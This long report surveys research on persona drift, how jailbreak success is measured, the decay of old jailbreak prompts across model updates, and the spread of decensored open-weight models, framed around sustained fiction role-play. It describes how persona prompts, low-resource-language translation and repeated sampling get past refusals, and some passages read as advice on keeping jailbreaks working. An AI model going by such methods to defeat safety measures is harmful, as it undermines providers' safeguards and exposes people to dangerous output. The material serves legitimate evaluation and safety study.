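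Li and colleagues suggested that the cause might be attention decay. A model's attention mechanism gives some parts of the context more weight than others, and the opening instructions tend to receive less weight as the conversation grows. A character card of 500 tokens makes up half of a 1,000-token context but only 2.5% of a 20,000-token one. The card's direct influence may therefore shrink, while its indirect influence lasts through the story it helped to produce. In later scenes, the model will imitate the early portrayal of the kidnapper, whether it was good or bland.

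The assistant can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied this by measuring activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. It built on Anthropic's *persona vectors*, patterns of activity inside a network that control character traits.

Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded 1,200 replies for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and compared them with the activations when the model answered as itself. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the normal assistant. Reviewers and consultants were near the assistant end of this scale, which the team calls the Assistant Axis, and bards and ghosts were near the other end. Models already had a similar axis before post-training, associated with helpful human types such as therapists. This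 fits the idea that post-training refines a character the model had already learned.

They then tracked each model through 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other language models playing the users. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Requests to write in a particular voice could also move them away, and role-play requires writing in a particular voice on every turn.

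Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends more on the user's latest message than on where the model was before, which complicates the idea that evidence simply builds up. The latest message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A plain practical question can therefore pull a model back towards the assistant, as a run of such questions did in one of their examples. But the latest message depends on the conversation so far. Someone who has spent forty turns in a role-play set in a cellar is unlikely to ask about spreadsheets next, so the opening can also influence the model through what the user writes.

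A model can move far from the assistant without becoming dangerous. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The correlation between distance from the assistant and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Training that only kept a model close to the assistant would therefore interfere with a lot of harmless fiction.

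These were mid-sized models that did not reason before answering, but more recent work has also found drift in leading models. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a real programming session of 1,242 turns as the context for 23 models from ten organisations. At various points, they copied the conversation and asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. A model that says it has no preferences in a fresh conversation might answer "Python" after the long session. Another language model scored how assistant-like each reply was, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared these scores with those for replies given after meaningless filler of the same length. For 17 of the 23 models, scores were at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler.

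Ding and colleagues often found the change at the first point they measured, and it didn't steadily increase, which is evidence against explaining drift by length alone. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the details of the conversation may matter less than the general kind of text. But they measured the manner of the replies rather than their harmfulness, and a model saying that it likes Python poses little safety risk.

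Ding and colleagues restored the assistant's manner in nearly all the models they tested by inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its role and gave an example of the expected style. Control experiments suggest that the reminder's content may not have mattered much, and that most of the effect came from the break in the conversation's style. Providers can also leave the chat model unchanged and use classifiers that read whole conversations.

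Lu and colleagues intervened inside the network, with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the network's activations at one layer, v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has a length of 1 and τ is 5, the formula changes nothing when the model is at 8. When the model falls to 3, the formula adds 2 in the direction of the assistant to bring it back to 5. In the terms of Bigelow and colleagues, adding activity along such a direction is like changing the starting odds, regardless of the context.

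The team tested capping on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a jailbreak prompt that assigned the model a persona. Without such a prompt, between 0.5% and 4.5% of the replies were harmful, depending on the model. With one at the start of the conversation, between 65.3% and 88.5% were. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in the two models they tested it on, without lowering their overall scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Given the starting rates, more than a quarter of the replies would still have been harmful.

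None of those four tests measured fiction. In one example, a capped model still accepted the role of a corrupt information broker, but it refused the user's requests or steered them towards ethical alternatives. That's a good result if the user wants real help with a crime, but in a thriller, capping could produce a kidnapper who is still called a kidnapper but gives the detective sensible advice.

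## How is it measured whether a model's refusals have been overcome?

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of tests that a judge counts as successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this is normally a share of requests, not of attempts. If a model refuses the same request 99 times and answers it once, many studies count that request as a success.

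The result therefore depends on which requests researchers test, how many attempts they allow, and who or what judges the answers. These choices differ between papers and often aren't explained clearly.

### Which requests

Some widely used lists of forbidden requests are poor. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of the 520 requests in one popular list asked for bomb-making instructions. Another list included a question about whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms" but gave no symptoms. Souly and colleagues compiled 313 requests that leading models refused and that had checkable answers.

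Other lists include requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. The tested models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. One request in the adult category was about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, there was only one where an answer would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules.

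Providers allow a lot of dark material in fiction, so if a list of forbidden content includes every violent or sexual scene, a model that writes a permitted scene will look jailbroken.

### How many attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The paper's method got 392 answers per request, while the rival got only one.

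Another experiment used no jailbreak. Each of the 160 requests was sent unchanged to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with the randomness of the model's replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged successful. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best jailbreak it tested on the same model, though with a different judge. Some of the apparent effectiveness of elaborate jailbreaks may therefore come from repetition.

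Counting many attempts isn't wrong in itself, but the result can't be compared with a figure for single attempts.

The formula also works only for one request at a time. If half the requests on a list have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, the average is 1%, and the formula gives 63% for 100 attempts. The true figure is 43%, because the requests in the second half never succeed, however often they are repeated.

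### Who judges the answers

The simplest judge is a program that searches each answer for stock phrases of refusal, such as an apology, and counts the answer as a success if it finds none. A more demanding method is to have a language model grade the answer. Souly and colleagues use the formula

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge gives the answer two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing it is, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no useful content. An answer rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores 0.5.

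*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of judging whether an attack had worked: a keyword search, a classifier trained on human preferences, and the open-weight model Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. The comparison covered eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests per model, giving 150 cases for each attack.

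The judges disagreed most about the attack that translates the request into a language with little training data. The keyword search counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and Qwen3 four (2.7%). The attack therefore ranked first of the eight under the keyword search and the classifier, and last under Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

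The classifier and Qwen3 also disagree with each other, so the difference isn't simply that the keyword search is lenient and the others are stricter. When one attack presented the request as a science-fiction story, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while Qwen3 found 56 (37.3%). Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so they couldn't tell which judge was more accurate. This is worrying for anyone interested in role-play, because one of the sharpest disagreements concerned fiction.

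In a separate experiment, they sent each of the 50 requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B 100 times. The success rate was 100% according to the keyword search, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to Qwen3. One of the researchers put it at about 42% after an informal reading. Some answers without refusal phrases were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of 50 failed answers about 39.5% of the time. A method that never works could then have a reported success rate of nearly 40%.

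### Checking the judges

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the judges. They combined 60 harmful requests with 11 jailbreak methods, collected answers from GPT-4o mini, and removed the obvious refusals. People then labelled 330 of the remaining answers, counting an answer as a success only if it was complete, clear and on topic. Agreement between three labellers on a sample of 100 answers was 0.86 (Fleiss' kappa).

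The published figures imply that only 73 of the 330 answers that got past the refusal filter, about 22%, delivered what the request had asked for.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Real successes it found | Share of its "successes" that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts nearly any willing, related answer | 29% | 99% | 24% |
| Safety classifier with a fixed policy | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT instructions | 81% | 26% | 69% |
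| JailMeter | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The second row shows why accuracy alone can mislead. Since 78% of the answers were failures, a judge that labels every answer a failure is right 78% of the time. Another judge, which used the method from *Do Anything Now*, was 71% accurate and also identified none of the real successes. This doesn't necessarily undermine the success rates in that paper, since Huang and colleagues ran the method with a different model on deliberately difficult cases.

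JailMeter extracts the parts of an answer that bear on the request and judges only those. This seems to help, but its 97% accuracy is probably overstated. Huang and colleagues designed the tool, the definition of success and the test, and they used part of the test set to choose one of the tool's settings. Accuracy also fell to 91% when they ran JailMeter on GPT-4o, a more capable model than the GPT-4o mini they had used. With the StrongREJECT instructions, the still more capable GPT-5.1 found no real successes, apparently because it applied the strict criteria too rigidly. Nguyen and colleagues' 2.7% may therefore be too low, although their reading of the translated answers suggests that the true figure was far below 96%.

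A judge can also distort comparisons between models. The success rate it reports is, on average,

reported rate = d × s + f × (1 − s)

where s is the true success rate, d is the share of real successes the judge detects and f is the share of failures it wrongly accepts. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. JailMeter's own finding that newer models generally resist better depends on its errors being similar across models. The same caution applies to published compliance rates for decensored models.

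### Willing answers and useful answers

Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4, but the answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then compared several automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The keyword search overrated the answers by an average of 0.48, while their own scoring method was off by only 0.01.

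"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tests the hypothesis that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more willing to answer. To separate the two effects, the study applied 37 jailbreaks to a decensored model, which would answer the requests anyway. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in ordinary models tended to worsen the decensored model's answers and to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions.

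Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this loss with answers that are simply right or wrong. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

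The second accuracy counts only questions that the model answered. If a model normally gets 90% right and gets 45% right after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%. In the experiments, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and it had no clear link to how often a jailbreak worked. It was no lower for larger models.

More recent results differ on that last point. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Losses were larger on reasoning tasks than on recall tasks. The study tested only Anthropic models, and it reported the best result from ten ways of asking each question, so a casual user might lose more. Still, a provider can't count on jailbreaks making a leading model much less useful.

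None of these experiments measured the quality of fiction, and it isn't obvious how to apply their definition of usefulness to a story. Suppose the detective in the thriller demands to know what happened in the cellar, and the kidnapper smiles and changes the subject. A keyword search would count that as a success. JailMeter would probably score it as a failure because the question goes unanswered, even though a reader might think it was the best line in the scene.

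### From one answer to a whole story

For a long story, the important number is the chance of a refusal on each turn, h. As in the earlier example of a model that stays in character on 99 turns out of 100, the chance of n independent turns without a refusal is

(1 − h)ⁿ

If each turn is independent, a model with a 2% chance of refusing at each turn has about a 36% chance of completing 50 turns without a refusal, compared with about 90% for a model with a 0.2% chance. In a test of single replies, the two models would avoid refusing 98% and 99.8% of the time, and most people would probably consider them equally good.

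Telling them apart takes a lot of testing. Fifty independent turns without a refusal show, with 95% confidence, only that h is below about 6%. Showing that it's below 0.2% takes about 1,500 such turns. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines the general problem of drawing conclusions about rare events from small tests.

If the user can regenerate replies and makes up to k attempts at every turn, the story stops only when all k attempts at a turn fail, so its chance of reaching turn n becomes (1 − hᵏ)ⁿ. With h at 2%, allowing a second attempt raises the chance of completing 50 turns from 36% to 98%.

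That figure depends heavily on refusals being independent across turns, which is hard to believe here. A 2% average could mean a 2% risk on every turn. It could also mean that each story has 49 harmless turns and one cellar scene that the model always refuses, in which case no story is completed and regenerating doesn't help. Or all the refusals could fall in one story out of 50, leaving the other 98% without any. A 2% average is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 98%.

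Whether refusals are independent across turns matters much less when they are very rare. The chance of at least one refusal can't exceed the sum of the chances on each turn. At 0.2% per turn, that sum is 10% for 50 turns, so at least 90% of stories finish without a refusal, however the refusals cluster. If the risk on each turn is always at least 2%, whatever has happened earlier in the story, at most 36% of 50-turn stories finish without one. *TRACE* (2026) derives both limits for unsafe replies, and the same mathematics applies to refusals.

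The general formula lets the risk vary:

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Here hₜ is the chance of a refusal on turn t, given that there has been none before. Statisticians call this the hazard, and use it to study how long patients survive or machines run. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies it to when a model under pressure first gives a wrong answer. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to a test of self-control in which a model has to keep waiting instead of eating. In that test, the hazard was nearly flat for some models, highest in the first few minutes for others, and peaked both early and late for a third group. There's no reason to expect the hazard of refusal in fiction to follow a simpler pattern.

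Unsafe answers in *TAF-MED* (2026) tended to occur in the same conversations. The paper reports 4,000 three-turn medical conversations in which the user planned to treat themselves. The share of unsafe answers was 26.4% on the first turn, 63.0% on the second and 53.1% on the third. If the turns had been independent, about 87% of conversations would have contained at least one unsafe answer, but only 71.6% did.

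### Tests that last many turns

Most published success rates come from single-request tests, so they are weak evidence about sustained role-play. A few benchmarks test longer conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open-weight models and found that the share of safe replies was high on the first turn but fell to as low as 15% on later turns.

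In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) used character cards and created 1,300 combinations of a user, a companion character and a situation. Another language model played the user and pressed for a particular harmful behaviour. Averaged over ten models, the share of conversations with such behaviour rose from 9.8% at one turn to 28.1% at seven. In the seven-turn conversations, 84% of failures first appeared after the opening turn, so a single-turn test would have missed them. Seven-turn rates ranged from 5% to 58% across models.

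But seven turns is still short, and the benchmark measures harm to the user, such as manipulation or control by the companion, rather than refusals. A low score could mean that a model refused, or that it stayed in character without harming the user.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) probably came closest to testing sustained role-play in *Persistent Personas?*. They had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation at ten points and added test questions, some harmful and some that only sounded harmful, such as how to kill a Python script (a computer program).

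At the start, models playing a character answered more of the harmful questions than the same models without one. As the conversation went on, the models stayed in character less, and their refusals of harmful questions rose towards the normal level. When the conversation was about the character, the models also refused more of the harmless questions. In these conversations, h therefore rose with length.

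This seems to contradict the other long tests, in which models became less safe over time. The most likely explanation is that the users behaved differently. In *CompanionSafe*, the simulated user kept pushing towards the harmful behaviour, whereas the conversations in *Persistent Personas?* consisted of interview questions or everyday tasks. A thriller that builds towards the cellar scene may be more like the first case, but neither experiment tested that. The test questions in *Persistent Personas?* were also unrelated to the story, and a model might refuse a sudden question about killing a neighbour but write the neighbour's murder as the next scene.

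No published benchmark seems to report the share of role-play stories that are still free of refusals after 10, 50 or 100 turns. A useful benchmark would have to include the dark scenes where refusals are likely, record how often the user regenerated a reply, and have readers check whether characters such as a kidnapper were still portrayed convincingly.

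## Do old jailbreak prompts still work on newer models?

Well-known jailbreak prompts that nobody has revised usually don't work on newer versions of the leading hosted models. A newer version may be a model released under a new name, or a service that has kept its name although the provider has changed the model or added a classifier. Downloaded weights don't change, so a prompt that worked on them in the spring should work just as well in the autumn.

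Model updates are hardest for users to notice when the model's name stays the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell when or how OpenAI updated its models. Researchers can still study such changes because OpenAI has also offered developers snapshots, dated versions meant to stay the same. If a prompt gets very different results from two snapshots, the update is probably the cause.

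### What updates did to the prompts of 2023

Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT at the time. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models weren't supposed to answer directly. They asked each question on its own and then with the role-play prompt that had the most votes in a large public collection, and labelled all the replies by hand.

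| Model | How they asked | Answered, March 2023 | Answered, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Plainly | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | With the role-play prompt | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Plainly | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | With the role-play prompt | 100% | 96% |

With 100 questions, GPT-4's fall of 47 points is far too large to be chance, but GPT-3.5's fall of four points could easily be. Over the same three months, the prompt lost more than half its effect on GPT-4 and very little on GPT-3.5. People who disagreed in June about whether it still worked on ChatGPT may have been using different models.

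Chen and colleagues think OpenAI probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4, but GPT-4 had also become worse at following harmless instructions. When they told it not to apologise or call itself an AI model, it complied on 74% of the sensitive questions in March and 19% in June. A jailbreak prompt is largely a set of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely may also be harder to jailbreak, whether or not anyone intended that.

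An update can also break ordinary prompts through changes that have nothing to do with safety. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed the tests.

Shen and colleagues followed more prompts over a longer period. They tested 55 prompts from the large families and 129 from the smaller ones on three snapshots of GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of forbidden questions that the model answered.

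| Snapshot of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak prompt | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Smaller families, average | Smaller families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The prompts did not wear out gradually. If they had lost a constant percentage of their effect each day, their half-life would be

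half-life = days × ln 2 / ln(starting rate / final rate)

For the large families, the half-life is about nine and a half years when calculated over the 104 days from March to June, and 54 days when calculated over the 146 days from June to November. Neither figure means much, because most of the loss probably came from one or a few changes on OpenAI's side. A prompt's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it works. It matters more whether the provider has made a relevant change since someone last tested the prompt.

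By November, the average jailbreak prompt worked worse than no jailbreak prompt. The model answered 41.6% of the questions when the researchers asked them directly, but only 10.3% when they added a prompt from a large family. The first rate is high because the questions covered 13 areas of OpenAI's rules, including legal advice and political campaigning, where the model often answered without a jailbreak. Of the 55 prompts, 39 had success rates below 10%.

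Shen and colleagues then combined the failed prompts with harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, and the model still refused. This suggests that the jailbreak prompt triggered the refusal, not the question. They suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. Rewording the prompts restored some of their effect, so the safeguard probably depended at least partly on their wording.

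The same study found five prompts with success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for more than 240 days, but this doesn't show that it worked throughout that time. The GPT-3.5 results come from the March snapshot, and on the November snapshot even the best of the 55 prompts worked less than half the time.

Still, the prompts that worked on the March snapshot generally worked on the June one, so they lasted at least three and a half months on this model. That's long enough for a prompt to spread from a private chat server to the public websites and collect a lot of votes.

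Three of the 129 prompts from smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time after the November safeguard. Old collections can therefore remain useful after most of their prompts stop working, as long as people keep reporting which ones still work.

### How quickly the prompts themselves change

A provider that blocks jailbreak prompts by recognising them has to update its detector as people write new ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* measured how quickly a classifier gets worse at detecting jailbreaks if nobody updates it. Piet and colleagues put together about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary ones, dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreak prompts were general-purpose templates, so the team added a different harmful request to each. They trained a small language model on the first month's prompts to tell the two groups apart, then tested it on the rest.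 They set its threshold so that it would wrongly flag about one ordinary prompt in 1,000.

The classifier missed 0.2% of the jailbreak prompts at first and 5.5% nine months later. That rise is bad for a provider because a single missed prompt can spread to thousands of people. But the classifier still recognised 94.5% of the later jailbreak prompts, even though it was trained only on data from the first month, so most of them must have looked a lot like the early ones.

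Because the changes were slow, the classifier could learn from its own output. Each week, the team had the current version label the new prompts, added those labels to the training data, and retrained it. Nobody checked the labels after the first month. Over the whole period, this kept the miss rate at 0.3%, compared with 4.2% for the classifier they never retrained. Retraining with correct labels did no better.

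This depends on having enough human-labelled prompts at the start. When the team started with one week of them instead of a month, and allowed three false alarms per 1,000 ordinary prompts, the classifier missed 2.7% of jailbreak prompts with weekly retraining, 4.4% with monthly retraining and 4.5% with no retraining.

The retrained classifier also depends on new prompts resembling old ones. The team tested it on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that look very different from those people share on forums. Among those that produced harmful replies, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

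Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that tests what a prompt does instead of how it is written. When a reply appears harmful, the detector takes the user's prompt, replaces the request with ten other harmful requests, and sends each version to a test model. If the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm, the detector flags the prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of the effective machine-generated prompts. It was less accurate than the retrained classifier on the main dataset, but its performance didn't decline over time.

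The study probably makes the prompts look more stable than they were. About 3,000 of the 3,900 prompts came from 76 originals. The team drew ten prompts for each day using the voting model described earlier. Each original appears about 40 times on average, with different requests, so a classifier that learned one in the first month could receive it again in December. The website that supplied the 76 originals also stopped updating after May.

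The team also counted each of the 76 prompts as appearing on the day its net votes peaked, which may have had the opposite effect, since a prompt that had been public for weeks could enter the data as new. It's hard to say how far these effects cancel out. The results are good evidence that popular wording changed over months rather than days in 2023, but 5.5% isn't a reliable estimate of what a provider would have missed.

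Whether a classifier recognises a prompt also doesn't show whether the prompt works. Of the jailbreak prompts that the retrained classifier missed, 43% had failed to produce a harmful reply. The study also provides little evidence about role-play, because the team had removed the role-play scenes and all jailbreaks that needed several turns. Role-play scenes might be harder to recognise because writers can change the characters, setting and plot, while a general-purpose prompt has to keep its basic form so that people can use it with any request. Nobody seems to have tested this.

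### Newer models

An old prompt may fail on an entirely new model even if nobody has tried to block it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared small models trained separately on the same mix of data. A jailbreak that worked on one did not necessarily work on another. The largest had only about a billion weights, so the effect may be weaker in leading models. But if chance differences between near-identical models can matter, it would be surprising if a prompt worked equally well on models with different sizes, data and training methods.

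Huang and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally succeeded less often on newer models. They used a smaller version of their JailMeter judge to retest 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. The trend was clearest within a single family of models.

Larger models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than smaller ones, because the smaller ones often couldn't follow a complicated prompt and produced something incoherent or off topic. Better safety training makes an old prompt less likely to work, but a greater ability to follow long instructions can have the opposite effect. A role-play prompt that was too complicated for a small model in 2023 might therefore work better on a larger one, unless improved safety training offsets this.

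Some methods also did much worse in the retest than in the papers that introduced them. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to earlier judges, which had counted a response as a success even when the method had changed the request so much that the model answered a different question. Because judges differ, as Nguyen and colleagues found, a lower success rate in a newer paper doesn't by itself show that models have improved.

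The trend has exceptions. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Franco reports that automated attacks succeeded in 5.76% of attempts on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on the newer Fable 5.1, though he used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1. Fixed templates, which are essentially what old collections contain, succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on the two models tested with them. On leading models, the main danger now seems to come from prompts that a person or program has written or adapted for the specific model.

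### How long it takes to find a new jailbreak

If the old prompts have stopped working, people need to find new ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first for biological misuse and more than seven hours for the second, roughly a 40-fold increase.

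The experts broke the earlier model with a publicly known attack, so at least one leading model from 2024 or 2025 was still vulnerable to an old jailbreak. They had to develop a new attack for the later model, which partly explains why that test took longer.

Models don't seem to become resistant just by becoming more capable. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the institute's red team (the group that attacks models to test them), attributes improved resistance mainly to deliberate investment in measures such as separate classifiers and additional training.

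That would explain why models from the same period differ so much. According to Davies, the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others took about five hours. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports an even larger difference among four leading models that the safety research group tested in July. The group estimated the cost of reliably getting each model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000, but broke each of the other two for less than $300. Knowing only that a model is new therefore tells you little about how well it resists jailbreaks.

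The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) gives the most recent figure for expert time. Davies and his team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That is close to the earlier seven hours, but the model and subject were different, so the two figures don't show whether defences had improved.

These times measure the work of finding a jailbreak, which people who copy the prompt don't have to repeat. If an expert spends seven hours on a prompt and 1,000 people copy it, that is about 25 seconds of expert time per person. Longer searches help providers more if providers can also make the resulting prompts stop working soon after they are found. The institute reports the weaknesses it finds to the companies so that they can fix them, whereas someone who shares a prompt in a private group may try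 to keep it working for as long as possible. There seems to be no recent measurement of how long newly shared prompts keep working on leading hosted models.

### Models that stay the same

Some of the prompts that failed on ChatGPT in November 2023 can still work on other models. Shen and colleagues also tried the 55 prompts from the large families on Vicuna, an open-weight model. Vicuna answered 47.7% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak prompt, 65.6% on average with one, and 95.0% with the most effective prompt. Anyone who kept a copy of that model should get much the same results today.

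The settings have to be the same too. A different program may arrange the conversation differently before passing it to the model, and a compressed copy has slightly different weights from the original. Either could change how well a prompt works, but neither gives the developer a way to block it. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a developer can't patch a jailbreak in a model it no longer hosts. The developer can release a more resistant successor, but users don't have to switch to it.

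A user who keeps an old model for this stability misses later improvements. A model from 2023 will usually write worse prose and lose track of a long story sooner than a current one. Someone who switches to a newer open-weight model for better writing can't be sure the old prompt will still work. It may well, since the institute has seen much less progress in protecting open-weight models than in protecting hosted ones. The user can also keep both models and return to the old one if the new one refuses a scene.

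### Whether the gains extend to fiction and sexual content

The largest improvements are in a narrow range of subjects. The seven-hour figure is for biological misuse, which the institute describes as one of the most heavily defended areas. When Davies and his team tested a single model on different subjects, they needed about five hours for biology and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

This helps explain why people can form opposite impressions of the same model. A developer usually publishes a system card, which describes a new model and how it was tested. Davies notes that the card may make a model look very robust, and then users quickly post examples of toxic output. The card and the posts can both be accurate if the card concentrates on biology and the users asked for something else.

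Improved safeguards probably help less with fiction than with biology. Some safeguards, such as specialised classifiers, cover only one type of request. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a category is easier to defend when it has few harmless uses, because the provider can be strict without annoying many legitimate users. Few people have an innocent need for detailed help with a biological weapon. But many people write about murder, abuse and kidnapping, so a filter strict enough to stop every jailbroken story would also stop a lot of stories that the provider allows.

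That is an inference, however, because the institute hasn't published a figure for fiction or for sex between adult characters, and those "other kinds of harm" might not include either. Newer tests don't cover them either. FAR.AI's ranking covers only chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that tests whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques, but the index deliberately starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns. The risks it names include offensive hacking, self-harm and child safety, but not violent fiction or consensual erotica. Non-consensual sexual imagery is left for a later version.

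The index includes harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a model can't get a high score by refusing everything. A test of fiction would need the same feature. Artificial Analysis gives more weight to refusing the harmful requests, which makes sense for the harms it covers. For fiction, where most requests are harmless, a different balance would probably be better.

It's unclear how much the old prompts ever helped with sexual content. In the March 2023 tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answered 76.7% of the questions in the pornography category without a jailbreak prompt and 83.8% with one. For illegal activity, the prompts raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%. Google's PaLM 2 answered fewer of the pornography questions with the prompts (44.6%) than without them (69.3%). The tests used questions rather than requests for explicit scenes, so they don't measure how often either model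 would have written erotica, but they do show that a prompt can appear to work when it makes little difference.

People can easily make the same mistake with a new model when they paste in a prompt from 2023, get the violent scene they wanted, and tell others that the prompt still works. The model might have written the scene without the prompt, perhaps because the provider now allows it. To check, they would have to make the same request several times with and without the prompt, on the same version of the model. The prompt could even be causing refusals, as the November 2023 results show.

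An update can also interrupt a long story in a way that a quick test would miss. If it slightly raises the chance of refusal on each turn, the first reply will rarely be affected, so most people who try an old prompt will report that it still works. But the extra risk adds up over dozens of turns. The user writing the thriller could paste in the old prompt and play through the opening without trouble, and the model could still stop playing the kidnapper when the detective reaches the cellar.

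## How do decensored models reach ordinary users?

Someone who wants a model that never changes can download an open-weight one. If they also want it not to refuse, they can download a version that another person has already altered. Further training or direct changes to a model's weights can weaken its refusals.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the research firm 10a Labs (2026), gives the most detailed account of how decensored models reach their users. It describes the models' path from their makers to the software that uses them, and covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

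### From producer to application

A producer takes an open-weight model from a large developer, weakens its refusals and uploads the result to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. 10a Labs counted 3,471 of these original decensored models, from at least 1,055 accounts. Most producers (61%) uploaded only one, while 22 accounts supplied 31% of the total.

Producers mostly start from models by Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. Models from Chinese developers were the base for 1% of new uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes this to the wide use of Alibaba's models, not to a preference for Chinese models.

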